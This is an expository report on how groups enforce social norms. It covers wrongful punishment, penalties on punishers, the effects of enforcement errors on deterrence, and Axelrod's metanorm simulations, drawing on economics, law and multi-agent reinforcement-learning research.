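# Wrongful punishment and second-order sanctions when agents learn to enforce social norms

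## Social norms, sanctions and the ways they go wrong

A social norm is a shared rule about which behaviour is approved or disapproved, and people enforce it with sanctions. Examples are waiting one's turn in a queue and doing a fair share of a team's work. A sanction, or punishment, is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for its behaviour, ranging from a frown to expulsion from the group. The agents may be people or computer programs that learn from experience how to behave. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study norms because groups often maintain them without police or courts, through members who punish one another. However, members are tempted to leave the punishing to others, and those who do punish sometimes punish the innocent. Many groups therefore also penalise people for how they used their power to punish, or for not using it. These penalties are called second-order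 sanctions.

### The two parts of a norm

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe norms as evaluations that belong to a community. One neighbour's dislike of wind chimes becomes a norm only when any typical resident expects the other residents to share it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, define norms precisely enough to program. Their definition combines a classification scheme, which labels every action either punishable or not, with an enforcement scheme, which imposes costs on agents who take punishable actions. Their agents forage for berries in a simulated world where some berries are taboo. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the software classifies the act as punishable by changing the agent's colour in the eyes of the others, who then choose whether to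 punish it. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private persons chose whether to enforce them.

A classification scheme can be a written rule, a judge, a convention about who has a good reputation, or a program that has learned from examples to attach the labels. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast use a small model to explain why the punishers must share the scheme. Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can gain by cheating them. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for one period. A boycott by one buyer costs the seller too little to deter cheating, but a boycott by both is enough. Each buyer has a private idea of what counts as cheating, and neither can see the other's. Neither will give up a period of trade without expecting the other to join in, so the seller cheats freely.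 A public classification of breaches solves the problem if each buyer knows that the other consults it too, and if it forbids enough of the conduct each buyer objects to that it is worth the trade lost in an occasional boycott. Collective punishment by ordinary participants can then do all the enforcing, without a police force.

A sanction works best when people recognise it as one. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, give the example of a car horn. A honk stings mostly because it is common knowledge among drivers that it is a reproach. Drivers also honk to warn of danger, and a driver who hears a warning may still feel punished. Vinitsky and colleagues also count it as approval when another driver is within earshot and does not honk. An observer can then learn what a group tolerates from the occasions when nobody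 punished.

### Why punishing is itself a contribution

If A harms B and B retaliates, that is second-party punishment. If C, who was not affected, punishes A, that is third-party punishment, which *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (2016) models. In the experiments in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004), almost two-thirds of third parties paid to punish people who broke a norm of fair sharing, and up to roughly 60% paid to punish failures to cooperate. Second parties, whose own earnings had suffered, punished much more strongly. *Cooperation and Norm-Enforcement under Impartial vs. Competitive Sanctions* (Krügel and Maaser, 2020) mentions the worry that subjects in such experiments punish because they guess that the experimenter expects it.

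Researchers usually study the cost of punishing in the public goods game, a simplified version of any joint project that benefits people whether or not they helped. In *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) ran a version with human subjects. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four. Every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. If *c* is a player's own contribution and *C* is the sum of all four, the player earns 20 − *c* + 0.4*C*. The dilemma arises whenever a contributed token returns less than one token to each player but more than one to the whole group.

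If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 tokens and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps their 20 tokens, the pot grows from 60 to 96, each player receives 24, and the free rider ends with 44. The players can then punish each other at the rate Krügel and Maaser use in their experiment, where one point costs the punisher one token and the target two. Suppose one contributor spends seven points on the free rider.

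| | Free rider | Contributor who punishes | Each of the other two contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| One keeps 20 tokens, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| One keeps 20 tokens, one contributor spends 7 points | 30 | 17 | 24 |

The free rider now has less than the 32 tokens that contributing would have brought. If the free rider therefore contributes in the next round, the punisher earns 49 tokens over the two rounds, one more than each contributor would have earned if nobody had punished and the free rider had carried on. The other two contributors earn 56 each, because they benefit from the better second round without spending anything on punishment. Every contributor therefore wants the free rider to be punished but would prefer that another contributor do it.

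Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem: people who contribute to the joint project may still free-ride on those who guard it. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how contributors who never punish do better than punishers and gradually displace them, until too few punishers remain and ordinary free riders return. The target may also retaliate, which puts punishers at a further disadvantage. Punishing people who fail to punish is a burden too, so it invites free-riding at a third level and, as Ozono and colleagues observe, so on without end. Yet *When Punishment Pays* calls punishment widespread in human societies and cites animal cases too, such as superb fairy-wrens that punish subordinates for failing to help. Ozono and colleagues, on the other hand, cite an anthropological survey in which people in small-scale societies very rarely punished free riders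 one to one. How much people punish at a loss to themselves outside the laboratory is therefore disputed, and results from laboratory games should not settle it.

### Four sources of wrongful punishment

The free rider in the table deserved its punishment because it had violated the norm. Wrongful punishment means punishing, by mistake or on purpose, an agent that did not violate the norm. In statistical terms, wrongful punishment is a false positive and an unpunished violation is a false negative.

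Some punishers misperceive the act. For example, a parent might see chocolate around a child's mouth and scold the child for stealing a biscuit, when the child's grandmother had given it to them. Punishers often don't see the act, so they rely on indirect evidence that can mislead them.

Some punishers correctly perceive a violation but punish the wrong individual. For example, a teacher hears whispering and gives detention to the pupil sitting next to the whisperer. Software agents make this error too. In Köster and colleagues' simulated berry world, an agent punishes by firing a beam, and it has to learn to steer and aim before it can reliably hit the agent that broke the taboo.

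A punisher can also see the act and identify the right person but apply the wrong rule. For example, a newcomer to a block of flats reports a neighbour for drying laundry on the balcony, which was forbidden in the newcomer's last building but is acceptable in this one. The two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model would make the same mistake if each boycotted the seller based on their own definition of cheating.

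Finally, some punishers know that the target is innocent, or do not care. A café owner might post a one-star review of a rival to draw away customers, or to get even for an earlier bad review. In the games that Vinitsky and colleagues simulated, agents could sanction one another with a beam that froze the target, and freezing a competitor also left more berries for the shooter. Experimenters call punishment antisocial when the target is someone who cooperated. The term covers malicious punishment of cooperators, but because it depends on the target's behavior and not the punisher's motive, it can also cover punishment that results from clumsiness or confusion.

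These causes need different remedies, but a count of the innocent people punished doesn't distinguish between them. Better evidence would have helped the parent and the teacher, and a notice by the front door would have helped the newcomer. The café owner already has all the information needed and will stop only if the penalty for the false review is large enough.

### Penalties for the punishers

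Second-order sanctions penalise either agents who let a violation go unpunished or agents who punish the innocent, which is called wrongful punishment. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called a norm of penalising those who fail to punish a metanorm. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses the word more widely, for any informal rule about how to enforce norms, and such rules vary substantially across societies. As everyday examples of holding punishers to account, Krügel and Maaser cite communities that ostracise people who refuse to help shun an offender, and managers who must answer to a supervisory board for how they discipline their staff.

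A penalty for not punishing directly addresses the second-order free-rider problem, because people who abstain now lose something. Ozono and colleagues describe a simple case in which four people each hold one token and may pay it into a fund, which spends what it collects on punishing those who did not pay. When each token paid in removes one token from the targets, a person does better to hold back if at most one other pays, and better to pay if all three others do. It is therefore stable for everyone to pay, and also for no one to pay. The penalty turns a dilemma, in which holding back is always the better choice, into a coordination problem, in which people want to do what the others are doing. It can sustain enforcement once enforcement is under way, but a group in which nobody enforces may stay that way.

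The effect of second-order sanctions on innocent people depends on how well the punisher can tell them apart from the guilty. For example, a shop guard may see a customer leave with a bulging coat and not know whether it hides stolen goods. If the employer docks the guard's pay for every thief who gets away, the guard will stop people on slight suspicion, but if the employer docks it for every honest customer stopped, the guard will let doubtful cases go. The first penalty lowers how sure the guard must be before acting, and the second raises it. The two penalties conflict only in doubtful cases, because with perfect evidence the guard could satisfy both by stopping all thieves and nobody else.

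French criminal courts offer a rough parallel. Ouss and Philippe (2016), in *The impact of the media on court decisions*, compared sentences with the content of the previous evening's television news. In the assize courts, where lay jurors sit beside professional judges, sentences were heavier after reports of crime and lighter after reports of miscarriages of justice. Philippe and Ouss (2018), in *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection*, put the increase after crime coverage at three months. According to IPP's *The impact of the media on court rulings*, news of natural disasters or unemployment had no effect, and no news affected courts composed solely of professional judges. The jurors did not face fines, so the case is only suggestive. Krügel and Maaser think the coverage may have made jurors more aware of what the public felt, or may simply have made them think more about crime.

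In practice the same reviewer often penalizes both leniency and harshness. In one version of Krügel and Maaser's experiment, a bystander with 30 points can spend some of them to punish players in a public goods game. A fourth party then says whether it agrees with the bystander's decision. If it agrees, the bystander keeps the remaining points; if not, the bystander gets 5. The bystander has to guess whether the fourth party is more likely to object to leniency or to harshness.

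### How simulated agents come to punish

Much of the evidence on second-order sanctions comes from simulations, and these are of two main types.

An evolutionary model changes the share of each strategy in a population, while individuals learn nothing. The modeller gives agents fixed strategies, such as "contribute and punish free riders" or "contribute and never punish", lets them interact, and adds up their payoffs. Strategies that earned more leave more copies in the next generation, by inheritance or imitation, and random mutations occasionally introduce others. A strategy succeeds by earning more than the others, so the punisher in the table, with 17 tokens against 24, is at a disadvantage even if the punishment later raises everyone's income. According to *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, punishment and cooperation can evolve together in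 such models when something else already favours cooperation, for example when agents can build reputations or interact mainly with their neighbours. The modeller introduces wrongful punishment, either by including a strategy that punishes cooperators or by adding noise, such as a 5% chance that an agent mistakes a contributor for a free rider. The rate of honest mistakes is then an assumption of the model, and an agent cannot lower it by paying closer attention.

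Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error within the life of a single agent. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that the programmers have attached to events such as eating a berry. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems a neural network usually holds the policy, and the algorithm changes the network's weights in small steps to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Success is the total reward over time, *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor *γ*, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared world, so the best behaviour for each keeps changing as the others change theirs. The agents of Köster and colleagues start with no concept of a rule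 and see only coloured pixels. They must learn how to move, how to aim and which agents to punish to gain reward. Their mistakes come from imperfect learning, not from added noise. In such a simulation, a penalty for wrongful punishment can therefore make agents more cautious and also give them a reason to learn to tell violators from everyone else. It can also teach them to stop punishing altogether, if that is easier to learn.

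### Following the norm or only punishing more

A second-order sanction can make agents punish more often without giving them more reason to follow the norm. Suppose that agents at first punish 50% of violations and 10% of compliant acts, and that these figures rise to 90% and 50% after the group introduces a penalty for not punishing. A report that gave only the figure for violations would make the penalty look like a success, even though compliant acts are now punished five times as often. An agent's reason to comply comes from the difference in punishment rates, which is the probability of punishment after violating minus the probability after complying. That difference is 40 percentage points both before and after the penalty is introduced.

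The total amount of punishment is no better a guide. When Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a motive to punish in line with the group, collective earnings rose in both of their games, but the number of punishing shots stayed about level in one and increased in the other. They conclude that the improvement must have come from how the agents used the punishment beam. It is more direct to count deserved and undeserved punishment separately, as *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) does for reinforcement learners. Early in training, populations with third-party punishment had the highest ratio of just to unjust punishment. They never eliminated unjust punishment, but still ended up with more cooperation than populations in which agents punished directly. High cooperation therefore does not prove that the right agents are being punished.

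Counting wrongful punishments requires a standard for who is innocent. Köster and colleagues have one because they wrote the taboo into the software. Vinitsky and colleagues deliberately set none, and in their simulations a violation is whatever the group has tended to punish so far. If such a group starts by punishing a harmless act, its members may learn to punish that act very consistently, and only someone with a different norm in mind could call them wrong.

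## How penalties for error change the decision to punish

The shop guard who sees a bulging coat has to decide how sure is sure enough to stop the customer. A short calculation gives this threshold for any agent that tries to maximise its own expected payoff. The formulas and worked examples below are this report's own, except where a source is named.

### The threshold for punishing

Suppose an agent believes with probability *p* that the target violated the norm. Punishing lowers the agent's payoff by *c*, whether or not the target is guilty. A correct punishment also earns the agent a reward *r*, which might be a bonus, the gratitude of others or satisfaction. An agent that punishes wrongfully pays a fine *f*. One that lets a violator go pays a fine *m*, and one that leaves an innocent target alone neither gains nor loses.

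On average, punishing is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*)*f* − *c*, and holding back is worth −*pm*. Punishing is the better choice when

*p* > (*c* + *f*) / (*r* + *f* + *m*).

The fraction on the right is the agent's threshold, the probability of guilt above which it will punish. The numerator is what the agent loses by punishing an innocent target. The denominator is that loss plus *r* − *c* + *m*, which is what the agent gains by punishing a violator instead of letting the violator go.

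The values *r* = 35 and *c* = 20 come from Köster and colleagues' berry-foraging game. The table shows how fines of 20 change the threshold, and what an agent does if it is 65% sure of the target's guilt.

| Fines | Threshold | Decision at *p* = 0.65 | Most the agent would pay to learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | Punish | 7 |
| Wrongful punishment only (*f* = 20) | 0.73 | Hold back | 9.75 |
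| Not punishing only (*m* = 20) | 0.36 | Punish | 7 |
| Both | 0.53 | Punish | 14 |

If 100 cases each look 65% likely to be violations, an agent that faces no fines punishes everyone, including 35 innocent people. A fine for wrongful punishment spares those 35, but the 65 violators also escape because the agent can't tell the two groups apart. A fine for missing a violation has the opposite effect. If another 100 cases each look only 45% likely to be violations, the agent punishes no one without fines, but a fine of 20 for each missed violation leads it to punish everyone, including 55 innocent people.

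Two equal fines partly cancel out. The larger they are, the closer the threshold comes to 0.5, whatever the values of *r* and *c*. Imposing both still gives an agent in doubt more reason to look again before acting, as a guard might by checking a camera. The last column shows this benefit. With no fines, an agent that punishes at 65% certainty loses 20 in 35% of cases, so learning the truth is worth up to 7. With both fines, it loses 40 in each of those cases, and learning the truth is worth 14. The fines therefore double the value of checking while hardly changing how sure the agent must be to punish. A fine for not punishing doesn't raise this value by itself in this example, because the agent was going to punish anyway.

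This benefit disappears if no better evidence is available. It also shrinks if reviewers overlook errors, since *f* and *m* are averages. A fine of 40 that reviewers impose on only half of wrongful punishments counts as 20.

Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, models a judge with much the same problem. The judge dislikes both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and weighs each by the probability of guilt. But the judge can also adjust the sentence, and may convict a defendant whose guilt is doubtful while imposing a lighter penalty, which legal scholars call a compromise verdict. In American data, defendants whom the courts later exonerated had received lower sentences than other convicted defendants. Among the exonerated, sentences were higher where the evidence had looked stronger. This support is indirect because exoneration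 is an imperfect measure of innocence, but it suggests that the threshold formula is incomplete. Agents who fear a fine for error may still punish targets whose guilt is doubtful, but more mildly.

### Fewer violations make accusations less reliable

How sure an agent can be depends on the evidence and also on how common violations are. Take a detector that flags 90% of violators and 10% of innocent people. It might be a store alarm, a piece of software or an experienced guard's eye. If 20 of 100 people violate the norm, the detector flags 18 violators and 8 innocent people, so a flagged person is guilty with probability 18/26, or 0.69. If only 5 of 100 violate it, the detector flags on average 4.5 violators and 9.5 innocent people, and the probability falls to 0.32. The detector works exactly as well as before, but there are now more innocent people for it to flag by mistake and fewer violators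 for it to catch. In general, if a share *v* of people violate the norm,

*p* = 0.9*v* / (0.9*v* + 0.1(1 − *v*)).

Sarel's judge forms a belief in the same way, from the strength of the evidence and the share of the population that offends.

Successful enforcement therefore weakens the case for acting on the next flag. With no fines, the threshold is 0.57, so an agent punishes flagged people when 20% of the group violates the norm and leaves them alone when 5% does. The switch comes at a violation rate of about 13%, below which punishing on a flag loses money on average. If the agents all stop punishing, violations can rise until flags are worth acting on again, so a group with this detector may be unable to keep its violation rate much below 13% for long.

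A fine of 20 for wrongful punishment raises the switching point to about 23%, so agents would ignore the detector even when a fifth of the population violates the norm. A fine of 20 for not punishing lowers the switching point to about 6%. Agents would keep punishing at a violation rate of 5% only if the fine for not punishing exceeded 27, and they would then punish about two innocent people for every violator.

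Better evidence can solve this problem. Suppose a second detector is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, and agents punish only people whom both detectors flag. At a violation rate of 5%, a doubly flagged person is guilty with probability 0.81, which is high enough to make punishing worthwhile even for an agent that faces the fine for wrongful punishment. However, 19% of violators escape, compared with 10% under one detector. Independence is also hard to achieve. For example, two guards who both distrust bulky coats will flag the same innocent customers.

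### Deterrence depends on the difference in punishment rates

The threshold describes the punisher's choice, whereas other people's reason to comply comes from the difference in punishment rates. If the sanction costs its target *s*, and the probability of punishment is *q* after a violation and *w* after compliance, a person who complies avoids an expected loss of

*s*(*q* − *w*).

Someone who cares only about the average outcome will comply if the gain from breaking the norm is smaller than the sanction multiplied by the difference between the rates at which violators and compliers are punished. With a sanction of 35, punishing violators at a rate of 0.6 and compliers at 0.1 therefore deters any violation that gains less than 17.5, and so do rates of 0.9 and 0.4.

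The two pairs reduce the group's total reward by very different amounts. Suppose that every punishment lowers the punisher's reward by 20 and the target's by 35, and that a correct punishment also earns the punisher 35. That gain offsets the target's loss, so a correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 and a wrongful one lowers it by 55. These figures exclude fines for punishers. The table applies them to 100 encounters, 20 of them with violators, and includes the single detector for comparison.

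| Punishment rates (violators, compliers) | Difference | Correct punishments | Wrongful punishments | Precision | Recall | Cost to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 680 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 18 | 32 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 2,120 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 18 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 800 |

Precision is the share of punishments that fall on violators, and recall is the share of violators who are punished. Moving from the first row to the second raises recall from 0.60 to 0.90 but triples the cost, with no gain in deterrence. Moving from the first row to the third raises recall by the same amount, makes deterrence much stronger, and adds only 120 to the cost.

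Precision is also easy to misread because it falls when violations become rare, even if punishers are no more careless. With 5 violators in 100 encounters, the rates in the first row produce 3 correct punishments and 9.5 wrongful ones, a precision of 0.24. The difference in punishment rates avoids this problem but doesn't show how many innocent people are punished. A study of second-order sanctions should therefore report both punishment rates and the number of violations, so that readers can calculate all the other figures.

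Precision can also affect deterrence directly when part of the sanction is disgrace. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record weaker evidence of guilt. In the second row of the table, a punished person is more likely to be innocent than guilty, so sensible neighbours would not think much worse of them. This reduces the sanction, so the two pairs of rates no longer deter equally.

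### Does punishing the innocent weaken deterrence?

Economists who study law have debated for decades whether convicting innocent people weakens deterrence. The usual view is that it does, and it goes back to a 1986 model by Ivan Png. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) illustrates it with a fine of 50 dollars. If offenders face a 50% chance of conviction, their expected fine is 25 dollars, and anyone who stands to gain more than that from the crime will commit it. If the courts also convict 10% of the innocent, honest people face an expected fine of 5 dollars, so a gain of more than 20 dollars is enough to make the crime worthwhile. An extra percentage point of wrongful convictions therefore weakens deterrence as much as an extra point of wrongful acquittals, because each narrows the gap between the two expected fines by the same amount.

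Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, used a theft game to test how enforcement errors affect stealing. A player with 10 euros could take 10 more from a stranger, and faced a fine of 10 if the computer detected the theft. When the computer fined every thief and nobody else, 29.2% of the players stole. When it missed half of the thefts, 81.3% stole, and when it caught every thief but also fined half of the honest players, 86.5% did. When it had a 25% chance of making each error, 77.1% stole. All three kinds of faulty enforcement reduced the difference between the punishment rates of thieves and honest players from 1 to 0.5, and all three had similar effects. The increase in theft was this large partly because the fine equalled the amount stolen, so any error made theft more profitable on average than honesty.

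In a second study, with 144 new participants who each decided once, 91.7% stole under wrongful fines, compared with 75.0% under missed thefts. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute this gap to the stakes. Under wrongful fines, an honest player risked ending with nothing, while a thief was certain to keep 10 euros. Under missed thefts, honesty guaranteed 10 euros and theft offered a chance of 20. Most people value their first 10 euros more than their second. When the experimenters changed the starting money to swap the stakes, the gap reversed, with 94.4% stealing under missed thefts and 77.8% under wrongful fines. The type of error made little difference in itself, but a wrongful fine hurts most when the person fined has little money.

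In *Judicial error and cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016) ran a public goods game in which an authority sometimes fined full contributors or let free riders off. Both errors reduced cooperation to a similar degree. This game is closer to a group enforcing a norm, though an authority, not the other players, imposed the sanctions.

*Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando 2004, final version 2006) is the main challenge to the usual answer. Lando separates mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. A speed camera that misreads a car's speed makes a mistake about the act, like the parent who took an innocent snack for a theft. Such mistakes reduce the reward for driving slowly, as Png supposed. A camera that misreads a number plate makes a mistake about identity, like the teacher who gives the wrong pupil detention. The owner of that plate may receive someone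 else's fine whether or not they speed. This risk raises the punishment rates for speeders and non-speeders equally, so the difference between the rates stays the same. In the 50-dollar example, the expected cost of 5 dollars falls on honest people and criminals alike, and the break-even gain remains 25 dollars.

Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their example, this lowers the chance of correctly convicting an offender from 50% to 40%, and the break-even gain falls back to 20 dollars. The effect can be much larger if there are few offenders. Suppose 20 of 100 people violate a norm, and the punishers blame the wrong person for five of the violations. Averaged over all 100 people, the risk of being blamed for someone else's violation is 5%. But if the punishers would otherwise have found the real culprits, each violator's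 chance of escape has risen by 25 percentage points.

Lando doubts that police would have found many of the real offenders if they had not convicted innocent people. Even if there were one wrongful conviction for every ten offences, and correcting it led to the real offender 30% of the time, the expected sanction would rise by only about three percentage points. Police who close a case also move on to others, where they may do just as much good. Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, maintain that mistakes about identity do not in themselves lower deterrence.

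Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the real culprit would have been punished if nobody had blamed the wrong person. In a city with many unsolved burglaries, most culprits would have escaped anyway, so Lando's position is more plausible. Garoupa and Rizzolli are right about a classroom where the teacher will certainly give one of two pupils detention, because every mistake there frees a culprit. Small groups whose members punish one another will often resemble the classroom.

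Lando and Mungan add that a law-abiding person's risk of wrongful conviction is lower than a court's error rate, since most law-abiding people never face a court. If a court convicted 30% of its innocent defendants but only one law-abiding person in 50 became a defendant, the risk would be 0.6%. For harms such as robbery, a person who does nothing wrong usually gives no one a reason to bring a case. In a group whose members can punish anyone within reach, there is no similar limit on who faces punishment, so wrongful punishment could do more damage there than in courts.

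In all of these examples, people either comply or violate. Many real choices are matters of degree, and mistakes about the act can then make people more careful than the norm requires. A driver who knows that the camera sometimes reads too high may drive well below the limit. In *Legal Error*, Schwartz (1998) reports that models of such choices usually predict too much care, unless the errors are very large. Errors can also lead people to give up harmless activities that might attract a mistaken penalty. The theft game couldn't have detected either response because its players could only steal or not steal.

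Over-caution depends on the size of the penalty, as Schwartz shows with an example about a cricket ground. In the example, a 10-foot fence is sensible, but the courts mistakenly require 11 feet. If the owner of a 10-foot fence must pay for every injury, including those from balls that would have cleared 11 feet, it may be worth building the extra foot to escape all liability. If the owner must pay only for injuries that an 11-foot fence would have prevented, the extra foot isn't worth building.

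### How severe punishment should be when reports are unreliable

Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, work out how errors affect how severe punishment should be. In their model, members ask one another for help, such as a file or expert advice. When a member helps, the helper loses *c* and the person who asked gains *b*, with *b* larger than *c*. After each request, the person who asked reports whether the helper followed the norm, and the report is wrong with probability *ε*. A good report raises the helper's reputation one step, and a bad report drops it to the lowest level. The punishment is that others may refuse to help members with poor reputations.

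A member who should help will do so only if

*δ*(1 − 2*ε*)(*V*₊ − *V*₀) ≥ *c*,

where *V*₊ is the long-run value of the reputation that follows a good report, *V*₀ is the value of the lowest reputation, and *δ* is the weight the member gives to the future. The factor 1 − 2*ε* is the difference in punishment rates, since a member who breaks the norm receives a bad report with probability 1 − *ε* and a member who follows it with probability *ε*. If reports are wrong half the time, the factor is zero and nobody has any reason to help. In the version with only two reputations, and at the default settings of Zhang and colleagues, help worth 10 can cost at most 4.32 before cooperation collapses. With almost perfect reports the limit would be close to 7.2.

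If reports were always right, harsh punishment would do no harm, because members would follow the norm and never be punished. When reports are sometimes wrong, some well-behaved members always have low reputations. Harsher punishment increases their number, and they go without help that would have benefited them more than it burdened the helper. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that incentives should be just strong enough to prevent violations. They support this with an informal argument and computed examples, not a proof. In one example, they let a bad report lower a reputation by one, two or three steps. The best drop was one step when helping was a small burden, and it rose to two and then three as the burden grew and members needed a stronger incentive.

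The same reasoning applies to the first row of the earlier table. If a violation gains the violator 10 and the difference in punishment rates is 0.5, a sanction slightly above 20 is enough to deter it. A sanction of 35 would not increase compliance among people who face that temptation, but it would raise the total loss of the eight innocent targets from about 160 to 280.

In this model, one reputation rule provides both kinds of second-order sanction. A member loses standing for refusing to help someone who deserves it, and also for helping someone whom the norm requires them to refuse. The sanction against leniency can be weak, because members punish by refusing help, which lets them keep the payoff they would have given up by helping. Players in a public goods game have to give up some of their payoff to punish, so they need a stronger reason to do it.

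## Evolutionary models of punishing those who fail to punish

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Robert Axelrod used computer simulations to test whether a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish, would keep agents punishing. The simulations suggested that it would, but when other researchers later ran them for longer and with other settings, the norm often collapsed.

### The norms game

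*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt Axelrod's simulations from his description. In the simpler one, the norms game, each of 20 agents inherits two traits. Boldness is an agent's readiness to break the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. Each trait takes one of eight values from 0 to 1.

When an agent can break the norm, or defect, the computer draws a random number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that each of the other 19 agents will see the act. The agent defects if its boldness is higher than *S*. It gains 3 by defecting, and each of the others loses 1. Every agent that sees the defection can then punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 and the defector loses 9.

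Each agent gets one opportunity per round, and four rounds make a generation. Agents whose payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Axelrod doesn't explain how he kept the population at 20, so Galan and Izquierdo add or remove agents at random. Small random mutations occasionally change the traits.

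Suppose every agent has a vengefulness of 3/7, and an agent with a boldness of 5/7 defects when *S* is 0.5. Ten of the other 19 agents see it, and four of those ten punish. The defector ends with 3 − 36 = −33, each punisher with −3, and each of the six witnesses who did nothing with −1. Selection therefore works against both the defector and the agents who punished it.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003) reports that two runs ended with boldness near 1 and vengefulness near 0, while the other three ended with very little boldness and varying vengefulness. Axelrod concluded that the norm would eventually collapse. Boldness falls at first because many agents are vengeful. Vengefulness then declines because punishing brings no direct return, and once vengefulness is rare, boldness rises again. Galan and Izquierdo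 confirmed Axelrod's conclusion with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

### Adding the metanorm

In Axelrod's other simulation, an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it can itself be punished. Each of the 18 other agents, excluding the defector, notices the omission with the same probability *S* and punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punisher again loses 2 and the target loses 9. The table extends the example, using average values for the new penalties.

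| | Number of agents | Payoff in the norms game | Payoff with the metanorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | −33 | −33 |
| Saw and punished | 4 | −3 | −5.6 |
| Saw and did not punish | 6 | −1 | −37.9 |
| Did not see | 9 | −1 | −3.6 |

The witnesses who did nothing now do worse than the defector. A witness loses 2 by punishing but 34.7 on average by looking away, so selection favours vengefulness. However, the punishments raise the group's total loss from 16, for the defection alone, to about 315. If all ten witnesses had punished, the loss would have been 126.

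In all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, the agents became highly vengeful and defections almost disappeared. He concluded that a metanorm can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

Agents in both games may miss a violation, but they never mistake an innocent agent for a defector. Greater vengefulness can therefore only raise the punishment rate for violators, while the rate for compliers stays at zero. The metanorm would be much more dangerous if witnesses could be wrong. With a punishing cost of 2, no reward, no fine for wrongful punishment and an average loss of 34.7 for letting a violator go, the earlier formula gives a punishment threshold of 2/34.7, or about 6%. An agent in that position should punish anyone it thinks is more than 6% likely to be guilty. Axelrod's results don't show how many innocent agents a group of such agents would punish.

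### Running the model for longer

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times under Axelrod's settings, and then changed the settings one at a time.

| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, 100 generations | Almost always established |
| Axelrod's settings, up to a million generations | Usually collapsed |
| Mutation rate cut from 0.01 to 0.001 | Collapsed much sooner, and the collapse was more stable |
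| Cost and size of the penalty for not punishing both divided by ten | Collapsed quickly |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | Collapsed quickly, and almost permanently |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Established in almost all runs |

The norm fails over the long run partly because its early success leaves only violations that are hard to see. When every agent is fully vengeful, ignoring a violation saves 2 and brings an expected loss of 18 × 9 × *S*, or 162*S*, so agents gain by ignoring violations whenever *S* is below about 1.2%. In the stable state that Galan and Izquierdo calculate, agents defect only when *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4%, so the margin is small. If boldness falls a little further, the remaining violations are so hard to see that few agents will notice who ignored them. Forgiving agents then gain an advantage. As they spread, they also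 punish fewer of the other forgiving agents, which accelerates the decline.

Vengefulness can also disappear by chance. In a population without defections, vengeful and forgiving agents earn the same, so the average level of vengefulness drifts. If a defection occurs when that level is low, the norm may not recover. When mutations are rare, the periods without defections are longer, which gives vengefulness more time to drift. A stronger temptation to defect makes this loss less likely, because agents defect openly more often and those who see a defection but don't punish it risk being punished themselves. In this model, a norm can therefore be easier to maintain when people often want to break it.

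The result that most undermines Axelrod's conclusion comes from changing the payoffs. Under his settings, an agent can gain at most 3 from defecting in a single round, but it can lose up to 3,078 for not punishing, since it may ignore 19 defectors and 18 others may punish each omission. Galan and Izquierdo consider smaller penalties more realistic. People may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble at those who didn't complain about it.

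Readers may reasonably question whether the millionth generation of a model matters, since no society stays unchanged for that long. Galan and Izquierdo reply that nobody knows how much real time a generation represents, and that a metanorm that only delays collapse is not much of a solution. The objection also doesn't apply to the quick collapses in the table.

Starting conditions matter only in the short run, although Axelrod thought they were decisive. Mutation can turn any population into any other, so in the long run every starting population leads to the same mixture of outcomes. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutation, a population in which everyone had the same strategy would never change, so starting conditions would matter permanently.

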